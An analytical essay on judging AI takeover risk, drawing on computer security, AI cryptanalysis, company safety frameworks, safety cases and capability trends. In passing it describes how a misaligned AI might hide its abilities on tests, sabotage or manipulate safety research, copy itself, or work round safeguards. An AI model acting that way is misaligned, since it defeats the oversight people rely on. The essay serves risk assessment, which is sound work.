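Nielsen compares the current debate to early research on climate change. In the early 20th century, Arrhenius and Ångström disagreed about whether carbon dioxide could warm the planet because they believed different simple models, and researchers had no satisfactory model until the 1950s and 1960s. Nielsen thinks arguments about superintelligence are still at the stage of simple models. He and someone he greatly respects have opposite intuitions about recipes for ruin, and he says the question is too far from existing evidence for either to prove the other wrong.

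How much a fruitless search for takeover methods should reassure people depends on how likely the search was to find a method if one existed. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable method exists, and experts then search for one and find nothing. If they had a 90% chance of finding a real method, her estimate should fall to about 9%. If they had only a 20% chance, it should fall to about 44%. The argument from cognitive uncontainability is, in effect, that the second case is closer to the truth.

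Researchers could test that argument on a small scale with harmless tasks. They might ask experts to list every way they think an AI could complete each task, and to mark the tasks they consider impossible. If AI systems often succeeded by methods that weren't on the lists, that would be evidence of ordinary uncontainability. To test for the strong form, researchers could show the experts an AI's plan before it acts and ask whether it will work. The pessimists' case would be stronger if experts kept rejecting plans that then succeeded, and weaker if AI systems became much more capable but still used only the listed methods and failed at the tasks marked impossible.

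How much a superintelligence could discover by thought alone would probably vary by domain. Nielsen expects it to make discoveries this way where people already have very accurate theories. Where the facts depend on history, it would have to observe them. Nobody could work out from pure theory that human bodies use DNA, for example. Even brilliant physicists needed an enormous particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson.

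The board game Go, which needs no experiments, already provides some evidence. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, the AI system AlphaGo played an unexpected move that many praised as brilliant. Nielsen also quotes Ke Jie, one of the greatest human players, who concluded after seeing a later version play that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". AI can therefore find strategies that generations of experts have missed. This is good evidence of ordinary uncontainability, but not necessarily of the strong form, which would require experts to reject a winning strategy even after seeing it. It is weak evidence about takeover, which has no fixed rules and would depend on how particular people and institutions behave and on obtaining materials.

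Tests of ability have an advantage over tests of motive, because researchers can tell an AI to try its best instead of waiting for it to want something. But an AI that was hiding its abilities could fail deliberately, so a success would be more informative than a failure. Even a long series of genuine failures would mainly be evidence about the systems tested, and a much more capable one might still find something they had missed.

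## What computer security suggests, and where the comparison fails

Computer security engineers have spent decades facing opponents who look for whatever the designers missed, so both sides of the AI dispute draw on their experience. People who list takeover methods can point out that security teams also list attacks and fix the weaknesses they find. People who argue from AI's general features can cite security experts who think such lists are a bad way to defend anything.

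### Threat models and attack trees

Security engineers usually judge a system against a threat model, rather than asking whether it is safe in general. The threat model states what they are protecting, from whom, and how that opponent could attack. A diary with a cheap lock is safe from a younger brother who has five minutes, but not from a burglar with a hammer. Two people could disagree about whether the lock is good enough because they have different intruders in mind. Arguments about AI takeover often have the same problem, with one person picturing a program on a single company's computers and the other an AI that already runs the factories.

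Once she has a threat model, the engineer can draw an attack tree, a method that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. It looks like a fault tree, but the event at the top is something an attacker wants. Suppose a student wants to read an exam paper before the exam. With invented costs, the tree might look like this:

- Read the paper early, by any one of three routes:
  - steal the printed copy ($200), which means getting into the school at night ($50) and opening a cabinet ($150)
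  - bribe a clerk ($500)
  - copy the file ($300), which means learning the teacher's password ($100) and using her computer unnoticed ($200)

The engineer adds the costs at an AND gate and takes the cheapest branch at an OR gate, where the attacker can choose his route. The cheapest attack costs $200. If the school buys a cabinet that costs $1,000 to open, stealing the copy will cost $1,050, but the student can still copy the file for $300. The new cabinet would make cheating only $100 more expensive, and the school should then spend its money on protecting the computer.

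Now suppose nobody noticed that the print shop throws spoiled copies into an open bin, where a student could get one for $10. The cheapest attack then already cost $10, and the cabinet made no difference. Adding a missing branch to the tree can lower the cost of the cheapest attack but never raise it, so a tree with missing branches tends to make an attack look harder than it is. Leaving out obstacles, such as a caretaker who watches the bins, makes it look easier.

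An analyst could draw the same kind of tree for an AI, marking each step with the money, access or skill it would require. If the AI already exists, researchers can test its skills and cross out the branches it can't manage yet. For a superintelligence, the analyst would be guessing at almost all of these requirements.

### Credit for a demonstrated weakness

Computer security also has a norm that people get credit for finding a weakness after they show it is real, and sceptics of AI doom would like to borrow that norm. Many companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their software, and they usually want steps that their own engineers can repeat. They would not pay for a report that said only that a cleverer hacker could surely get in.

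An attack that Anthropic published in July 2026 met this standard. It targeted HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist future quantum computers. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in the scheme's mathematics. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the number of operations needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of roughly 67 million. The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

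The norm is looser than it may sound, though. Green (2026) explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that the attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had provided as a challenge. Breaking the full version would still take an impractical amount of work. Doubling the key size could in theory restore HAWK's security, but larger keys would undermine the efficiency that was its main selling point. Cryptographers accepted a partial demonstration because they understood how the weakened version related to the full one.

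In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky notes that the developers of the operating system OpenBSD treat any bug that crashes a program as a security flaw, even if nobody can see how to exploit it. He also quotes the computer scientist Ed Felten on companies that sent email from the made-up address donotreply@donotreply.com. They must have assumed that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

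People who worry about AI can therefore reasonably ask for some credit for partial demonstrations, such as an AI that gets past one safeguard in a test. They would still have to explain how getting past one safeguard relates to a takeover, which nobody understands as well as cryptographers understand key sizes. Sceptics can use the norm to decide who deserves a reward, but not to decide which flaws exist, since HAWK was just as weak during the two years when nobody could have claimed credit for breaking it.

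### Enumerating badness

The best-known criticism of securing computers by listing threats comes from Marcus Ranum, who helped invent the firewall. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Ranum (2005) called this approach "Enumerating Badness". He wrote that when people knew of only about 15 ways to break into a network, an engineer could consider each one and block it. By 2005, a typical antivirus program recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and between 200 and 700 new threats appeared every month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer, and he thought it absurd to track 75,000 bad things when he could list those 30 programs and block everything else.

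This policy, called default deny, can stop a virus that nobody has seen before, because the virus isn't on the list of permitted programs. Ranum had used a similar idea in 1994 to search a firewall's logs for signs of trouble. His first version looked for entries he knew were bad. His second discarded entries he knew were uninteresting and showed him the rest, which revealed problems he would never have thought to look for.

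Default deny appeals to people who worry about unforeseen dangers, and it suits an AI with a narrow job. A company could let an AI that schedules meetings read calendars and propose times, and block everything else. A general assistant would need a much longer list of permitted actions, since people want it for tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Permitted actions can also do harm, since an AI that may only send text can still deceive someone. A capable AI might also find a way around the software that enforces the list.

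The security writer Daniel Miessler thought Ranum was describing an ideal world. Most administrators look after systems that other people wrote, and barely have the power to get a patch installed, let alone redesign everything. Their systems have holes, and either somebody patches them or the company loses money. Ranum had also dismissed finding and fixing holes, arguing that if it worked, Internet Explorer would have run out of security bugs after ten years of patches. But users could still have been better off with the patches, even though the browser never became secure. Miessler offers no figures either, but attackers often reuse old methods for as long as they work somewhere, so testing for known attacks removes a real danger.

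Patching a hole after an attack requires surviving the attack, and this limitation matters more for AI than for browsers. A company usually survives a break-in and can learn from it. People could not issue a patch after a lasting AI takeover, so they would have to find the important holes beforehand, through tests or smaller incidents.

Ranum's essay is about how to defend a computer, and it doesn't estimate how likely any particular computer was to catch a virus. An AI pessimist can cite it for the view that blocking listed attacks is an inadequate defence, but it doesn't help us judge whether an unlisted attack will come, or whether it would succeed.

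### Arguments that rest on few assumptions

Yudkowsky makes a related argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2017. He uses "ordinary paranoia" to mean imagining attacks and blocking each one. "Security mindset", a term he takes from Schneier, is the deeper skill of looking for mistakes in your own reasons for thinking a system is safe, and making those reasons depend on as few assumptions as possible.

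His main example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that someone will steal the password file, so she hides it. Then she encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. She could encrypt that key and hide a second one, and so on up to seven, but an intruder who can read the disk can probably read all the keys. As long as the computer can recover the passwords, someone might trick it into doing so.

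The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, which is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer repeats the calculation on what she typed and compares the two results. A thief who steals the file can't log in by typing what he finds there. The programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk, but she still has to assume that the hash is hard to reverse and that users haven't chosen passwords a thief could guess. For that reason, the expert in the dialogue also protects the file as a second line of defence.

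Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI that might improve itself overnight. He thinks its developers should build it to stop after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a person's approval. Their safety then wouldn't depend on estimating how fast the AI is likely to improve, or on someone noticing in time. AI companies now set out arguments for safety in documents called safety cases, and a reader can examine one by asking what it assumes. The developers in Yudkowsky's example still have to assume that the AI measures its own improvement correctly and stops when it should, and ensuring this may be the hardest part.

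The dialogue also contains a point that helps sceptics. One kilobyte of input can take about 10^2,400 different forms. If 10^100 of those make a program misbehave, random testing would almost never find one, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program may. If no input makes it misbehave, the attacker's intelligence is irrelevant. Yudkowsky's expert makes this point herself when she says "it's not an arm-wrestling contest".

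Schneier, as quoted by Yudkowsky, warns people who judge their own defences that anyone "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, invented what he thought was a brilliant code as a student in the early 1970s. Years later he found the same code in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise. His failure to break it had reflected his own limited skill, and was hardly evidence that the code was secure.

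A sceptic who can't think of a way for AI to defeat humanity is in much the same position as the young Zimmermann. So is a pessimist who can't find a flaw in his own argument for doom, or one who can't think of a safe design and concludes that nobody will. Schneier's remedy is years of attack by the best people available. Cryptographers trust many codes mainly because capable people have tried to break them and failed. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and nobody has proved that an ordinary computer can't do this quickly. So even the field most suspicious of lists treats a long, serious and unsuccessful search for attacks as evidence of security.

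### Whether there is an adversary

Quintin Pope (2023), an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, argued in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that the whole comparison is misleading. Security engineers face people who are already trying to break in, while someone who trains an AI to have good values usually faces no such opponent. The training process adjusts the AI according to fixed mathematical rules, which don't change to defeat a method that worked yesterday. A misaligned AI could become an adversary, but pessimists have to prove that training will produce one. They can't assume it in order to justify treating training as a security problem.

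Pope illustrates the difference with a 99% success rate. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers switch to whatever gets through. Even an attacker who learns nothing has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts, if each has a 1% chance. A training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time doesn't become less effective in this way, and Pope considers it very close to a full solution. A 1% chance of creating a dangerous superintelligence would still be alarming, and it would grow if developers kept creating new ones, but it would be far from the almost certain doom that Yudkowsky predicts.

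Pope accepts that chatbots have real adversaries after release, because some users try to make them misbehave. He also thinks security mindset would be a terrible approach to raising children, though a commenter offered childproofing as a counterexample.

In a more serious answer, the same commenter agreed with Pope that the rules of training aren't trying to trick anyone but a misaligned AI would be. But training is a search for a system that scores well, and the commenter thought that only a narrow range of goals and training data would lead to a well-intentioned one. Developers therefore have to ask how their choices could go wrong before they start, because by the time the AI is "thinking back" it may be too late. MIRI's dialogue partly anticipates this reply. Its expert says that the important thing is a strong, systematic search for particular outcomes, which doesn't have to involve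 an enemy. A search that rewards high scores may find ways of scoring well that the developers never intended.

The reply gives developers a good reason to look for flaws in their training methods, but it depends on the premise that most choices lead to a misaligned AI. Pope disputes that premise, and establishing it requires evidence about how AI systems turn out when people train them, which computer security cannot provide. Yudkowsky concedes that the two fields differ, because an AI "should not be an adversary" if everything goes right, although he calls this a large "if".

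Pope's objection is much weaker when the question is whether a misaligned superintelligence would succeed if it tried to take over. That question already assumes an adversary, so methods for dealing with adversaries are relevant. The comparison still isn't exact, because developers build the AI and can inspect it, which a bank can't do with robbers.

### An AI's attack on lattice cryptography

In November 2026, cryptographers had an unusual chance to see a capable AI search for methods that experts had missed. Anthropic had set an unreleased Claude model to work on lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. A code can protect a secret by making an attacker solve a problem such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. This is easy in two dimensions but seems extremely hard in hundreds, even for a quantum computer. Structured lattices follow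 an additional algebraic pattern, which makes codes based on them more efficient than those based on unstructured lattices but might give an attacker something to exploit.

Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on structured lattices. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to produce digital signatures. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network of Cloudflare, a large internet company, according to Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

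On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers of results, with proofs that a computer had checked. One paper describes a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems, and the other three support the security of lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, some of whom had seen the results two weeks earlier, published its assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time of the attack, for a fixed number of structured pieces of size *n*, as roughly:

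n^(O(log n))

The O allows for a constant multiplier in the exponent. As *n* increases, the computation needed for the attack grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected, so the discovery is important in theory. But a method that is efficient for enormous inputs can be useless for ordinary ones.

As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(10 log₂ n). When *n* is 256, the old attack needs 2^256 steps and the new one 2^640, so the new one is far slower. When *n* is 4,096, the old attack needs 2^4,096 steps and the new one only 2^1,440. The new attack becomes faster once *n* reaches about 1,000. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and get extra security by using more pieces. The panel estimated that the real attack would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against even their weakest versions, a number it called "galactic". The attack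 is vastly slower than known methods that were already impractical.

NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for the standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in both standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who use the standards to do nothing for now, because hasty changes were more likely to cause a problem.

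### What each side can fairly conclude

People who expect AI to find unimagined methods have gained some evidence. Specialists had studied these lattices for years, and an October 2026 list of known attacks would have omitted this one. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes that week's news as an illustration that AI will solve problems in ways people didn't anticipate. The HAWK attack also supports him, but it favours the weaker form of the claim. Green was struck that it used no fundamentally new mathematics, only well-known tools that nobody had put together. Experts had missed the method but could understand and confirm it as soon as they saw it.

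The lattice result also shows an argument from general features working quite well. Cryptographers were wary of the extra structure before this attack existed, because a pattern gives an attacker more to work with, and the attack does exploit that structure. They suspected the right feature without naming a method, although they couldn't have known from this reasoning whether the attack would be practical.

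People who prefer to test particular methods can point out that the AI didn't break the standards. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic says it tried to extend the attack into a practical threat and couldn't. It also found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG considers this, together with the supportive papers, "meaningful evidence" that unstructured systems are secure. A practical attack may not exist, since an extremely capable attacker that knew the rules and faced no human defender reacting to its moves didn't find one.

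Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, draws a similar lesson about the standards themselves. He writes that the result should, if anything, increase people's confidence, because the AI companies are clearly looking for weaknesses and "this is the best they found". That inference works only if a company would have told somebody about a better attack. US officials gave a reason for caution the same day. They announced that AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affect some cryptographic systems in current use but do not create an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials did not publish the methods. Valsorda's best guess is that the discoveries concern some widely used elliptic curves, an older kind of cryptography. He also notes that the National Security Agency, which knew about the discoveries, was urging people to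 move to the lattice standards faster, which would be odd if the discoveries had damaged those too.

The panel has asked AI companies to report which systems they attacked without success, what they tried, and how much effort they put in. A list of successes alone makes every system look fragile. If companies also reported failures, people could start to judge how thorough each search was, and therefore how much a failed search should reassure them. Researchers who test whether AI can defeat other kinds of safeguards could publish their failures for the same reason.

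The failure to break ML-KEM is weak evidence that the rest of society could resist a superintelligence. Cryptographers choose problems that they can define exactly and have mathematical reasons to think are hard, then invite the world to attack them. Nobody designed governments, companies or human psychology that way. Attackers can also often avoid the mathematics altogether, since the easiest way to get a password may be to phone someone and pretend to be from the IT department. The discovery of a new theorem is likewise weak evidence that an AI could acquire armies and factories, because acquiring them takes more than thought.

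### From a design rule to a probability

The panel called the attack galactic but still recommended precautions in case the standards fail. It advised organisations to use the highest security level they can support, combine codes that rest on different mathematics, and make it easy to replace one code with another. It also wanted them to keep adopting the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. Knodel (2026) explains in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that cryptographers design for the possibility that any code will become obsolete, and that weakening the assumption behind a code doesn't necessarily break the code.

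The panel could give this advice without thinking the standards would probably fail. Suppose a bank can spend $1 million to make its codes easy to replace, and a successful attack would otherwise cost it $1 billion. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 0.1%. Someone who learns only that the bank's engineers recommended it can't tell whether they put the chance at 0.2% or 90%.

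The same is true of Yudkowsky's advice that AI researchers should presume every safety proposal is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to trust with a superintelligence, because accepting a bad proposal could lead to an existential catastrophe, which is far worse than the time and money lost by rejecting a good one. He adds that most earlier proposals have failed to be complete solutions, so the next one probably will too. He may well be right, but an incomplete safeguard doesn't have to lead to catastrophe. To predict one, a pessimist also has to argue that an AI would find the flaw and want to exploit it, and that nothing else would stop it.

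An ordinary front door isn't secure, since most burglars could get through it. But most houses aren't burgled in most years, because few people want to break in and those who do may get caught. A misaligned superintelligence might have a stronger motive than a burglar and less fear of getting caught. Whether it would depends on the AI, so people can't find out by examining the security of the systems it might attack.

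## How AI companies and regulators combine the two methods

AI companies have to decide whether to train and release each new model while people still disagree about how to assess the danger. Their safety frameworks, and the European rules that now cover them, start with a short list of dangers and add broader measures to catch some of the dangers it leaves out.

Some entries on these lists are broad. "Loss of control", for example, is an outcome, not a method, so a company that lists it still has to decide whether to examine the ways it could happen one by one or make one argument that covers them all.

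### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, lists four dangers. For each, it sets a threshold at which stronger precautions are needed and describes the argument a developer should then be able to make.

| Danger | When AI meets the threshold | What a developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | It could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
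| New types of chemical and biological weapon | It could replace one of the few specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Even well-funded teams will not become significantly more likely to cause one |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently raises the risk of a later catastrophe | It will not carry out such sabotage |
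| Automated research | It could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | It will not significantly help users, thieves or employees cause a catastrophe, and is unlikely to cause one itself |

The last column contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It expects to meet the first and third but doesn't guarantee it. Earlier versions of the policy had stricter wording. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, they tied each level of ability to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put those in place in time. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of safeguards too rigid for future AI systems and prefers to specify what a developer has to argue.

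The policy addresses unlisted dangers partly through the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, the company has to explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, and judge the overall risk as well as each listed one. Outsiders can then question its choice of risks. Anthropic also says it may pause development in cases the policy doesn't cover, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

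The automated research threshold probably does more to address unlisted dangers. Anthropic includes it partly because AI that speeds up AI research could make "all of the threats listed above (and more)" develop very quickly. This argument is based on a general feature, the pace of progress, and doesn't depend on any particular weapon or plan.

The pace is hard to measure. If the effective computing power behind AI grows ninefold in an ordinary year, doubling the rate of progress means it grows about 81-fold, because two years' progress happens in one. Anthropic also has to judge whether automation plausibly caused much of the speed-up. It revised its definition of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it has been difficult to pin down.

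In November, Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones.

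Outsiders can't easily check the decision. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

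### OpenAI's tracked categories

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An AI system reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High system and while it is developing a Critical one.

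In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The definition of Critical covers flaws not yet found, so testers can measure the ability without listing every attack it makes possible.

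The April 2025 version also has a second list, of research categories, for dangers that OpenAI takes seriously but doesn't yet track in the same way. These include AI systems that copy themselves, undermine safeguards or deliberately do badly on tests. To move to the main list, a danger has to meet several criteria, including that OpenAI can measure it. This rule is practical for a company that has to run tests, but OpenAI can't measure dangers that nobody has thought of. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, so its categories may change.

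The two companies' lists differ in important ways. Anthropic's table has no separate entry for cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI first declared a model Critical. OpenAI treats much of what Anthropic calls misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as a matter for research. These differences may reflect priorities more than oversights, but someone who read only one framework would get an incomplete picture of what leading developers worry about.

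OpenAI has also proposed a limit that doesn't depend on any list. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such a limit could reduce the danger from methods nobody has imagined, but somebody would have to decide how to measure AI's abilities against people's and how large a gap is safe.

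### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

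The chapter specifies four systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A provider that signs has to assess all four. For each, it develops scenarios, tests the model, estimates the risk, and defines measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.

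The provider must also separately look for other systemic risks. It must consider possible harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using what it knows about its own model and similar ones. It then examines the features of the risks it finds to choose among them. According to Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, these features include how fast the harm would happen, whether it would set off further harm, and how hard it would be to reverse.

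Once a provider identifies an additional systemic risk, it has to analyse it much as it would one of the four on the Code's list. The main difference is that if measurable levels don't suit the risk, the provider can use another test of whether it is acceptable. Suppose a provider finds that many banks rely on its model to make similar trading decisions, so one error could spread through all of them. This risk isn't on the list, but the harm could happen fast, cascade and be hard to undo, so the provider might have to treat it as a systemic risk.

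The search for risks relies on the provider's imagination and honesty, but the provider has a commercial interest in finding nothing. The provider must document the search for the EU's AI Office, which can ask why it dismissed a particular risk. Features such as speed and irreversibility also help a little with dangers that are hard to imagine, because a provider can start from them, rather than from a known disaster, when it asks what its model might do.

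### Describing a risk by its features and by its pathways

The Code asks for both general features and pathways. Chin shows what each kind of description adds by applying both to six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden and gradual loss of control, environmental damage, and conflict between countries. He describes them along seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause the harm.
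- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do.
- **Entity:** whether the danger comes from people, AI or both.
- **Polarity:** whether it comes from one agent or several interacting.
- **Linearity:** whether it follows a simple chain of causes or involves feedback and cascades.
- **Reach:** whether the harm spreads to people outside the activity.
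- **Order:** whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of one.

Each answer suggests defences that could work against any danger with the same feature. If a danger involves deliberate misuse, for example, a company has reason to check who is using its model. Chin notes that microscopic weapons would have much the same features as chemical or biological ones, so these checks might help against both, even though the pathways are very different. A company could therefore gain some protection against a danger that isn't on its list.

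The pathway shows where to put a defence. For a biological attack, Chin traces the steps from an AI design tool to the release of a disease. People can limit what the tool does, or act much later to make a pandemic less severe. They can do less early on about gradual loss of control, because the abilities that make AI dangerous also make it useful. Most of Chin's defences against it come later, such as making sure people who lose their jobs to AI can still meet their basic needs.

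Describing a process by its features can miss how it unfolds. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered within half an hour. The crash took minutes, but firms had spent years handing trading over to algorithms. Someone told only that loss of control would be gradual might not expect it to end so suddenly.

Chin admits that his choice of dimensions is subjective, and some of his classifications are hard to accept. For example, he classifies the reach of weapons of mass destruction as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on people directly involved in the activity, but most victims of a released disease would have nothing to do with it. He presents the six risks and their pathways as examples rather than a complete set, and he assigns no probabilities, unlike the quantitative models of Murray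 and colleagues. Knowing that a disaster would be fast, deliberate and hard to reverse helps with planning but doesn't show how likely it is.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a critic can see where the argument might fail. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

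Suppose a company wants to use an AI to write its software. One engineer argues that the AI can't cause a catastrophe by any route, because every serious plan would take weeks of sustained work and the AI loses track after a few hours in tests. Another engineer lists ways the AI might cause a catastrophe, such as hiding flaws in important programs or corrupting safety research, and explains why each would fail.

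The first engineer reasons from general features to argue for safety. This is easier than using them to predict a takeover, because if every route to takeover requires a particular ability, an AI that lacks it will fail by every route.

Her argument fails if the tests underestimate the AI. Testers may not give it the help that real users would. In a 2024 review of its own tests, Anthropic (2026) found that some had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or letting it reason step by step. The AI might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, or gain abilities later from better tools. She may also be wrong that a catastrophe requires weeks of sustained work by the AI, since people could gradually give up control to systems that never carry out a long plan.

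The second engineer's argument can still hold for a more capable AI if it relies on obstacles that such an AI couldn't remove. It fails if he has left out an important route or if several of his rebuttals depend on the same mistaken assumption.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines the two approaches. Its case on misaligned AI has eight main claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned. The report also assesses particular pathways and separately claims that "Threat modeling is sufficient". That claim is valuable because it makes the assumption of completeness explicit, so critics can challenge it. Lewis and his colleagues similarly wanted nuclear engineers to provide reasonable assurance that the missing accident sequences were minor.

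Combining the arguments helps less if the same problem can weaken both. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Either could undermine the first claim and make some of the pathways easier for an AI to follow.

Arguments from inability also get weaker as AI improves. Anthropic expects early safety cases on sabotage to rely heavily on what models can't do, and to need other evidence as the risk gets harder to rule out. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so required judgements "more subjective than we would like". So it wrote a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the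 threshold.

The evidence may become less trustworthy once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety case. Anthropic warns in its policy that these systems might be able to manipulate that research. Claude, one of the company's own AI systems, reviewed the assessment in the August risk report, which includes the review. Claude may well notice mistakes that people miss, but its approval would be poor evidence that Claude itself can be trusted.

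### What a time horizon measures

A company that relies on an AI's inability needs to know how long the argument will remain true. METR's best-known measure of general ability, the time horizon, can help with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR gives AI models a large set of tasks and rates the difficulty of each by how long people take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's original method fits a curve of this form:

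P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 27 hours and a *k* of 1 would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks and about 9% of 270-hour tasks. The hours measure human effort, and the AI may finish much faster.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

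Noticing this trend didn't require a list of dangers, and it shows how quickly a safety case can go out of date. If a company's argument depends on AI succeeding at 40-hour tasks less than half the time, and the trend continues, the argument will fail in about two months. If the limit is a month's work, or about 160 hours, it will fail in about nine months. A company's risk report could therefore become wrong before the next one is published.

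Extending the trend to estimate when AI could carry out a takeover requires assuming that the trend will continue for at least sixteen more doublings and that a takeover resembles a very long version of METR's tasks. The estimated date depends much more on these assumptions than on how much work a takeover would take. If a takeover required 1,000 years of skilled human work, at 2,000 hours a year, the trend would reach that length in just under five years. It would take only about a year longer to reach a takeover requiring ten times as much work.

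The second assumption is doubtful. In METR's tasks, nobody tries to stop the AI, and nobody switches it off if it fails. Newsroom America reports that models also remain weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A takeover would presumably require many decisions that nobody could check automatically.

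Even a perfect measure of ability would not show whether an AI would attempt a takeover or how well people would resist. Chess ratings can be used to estimate a player's chance of winning because they are based on past games, but there is no record of contests from which to estimate an AI's chance of winning with a time horizon of 27 hours, or 27,000.

### A delay that no incident prompted

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific security incident or concern led to the decision. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher safety standard.

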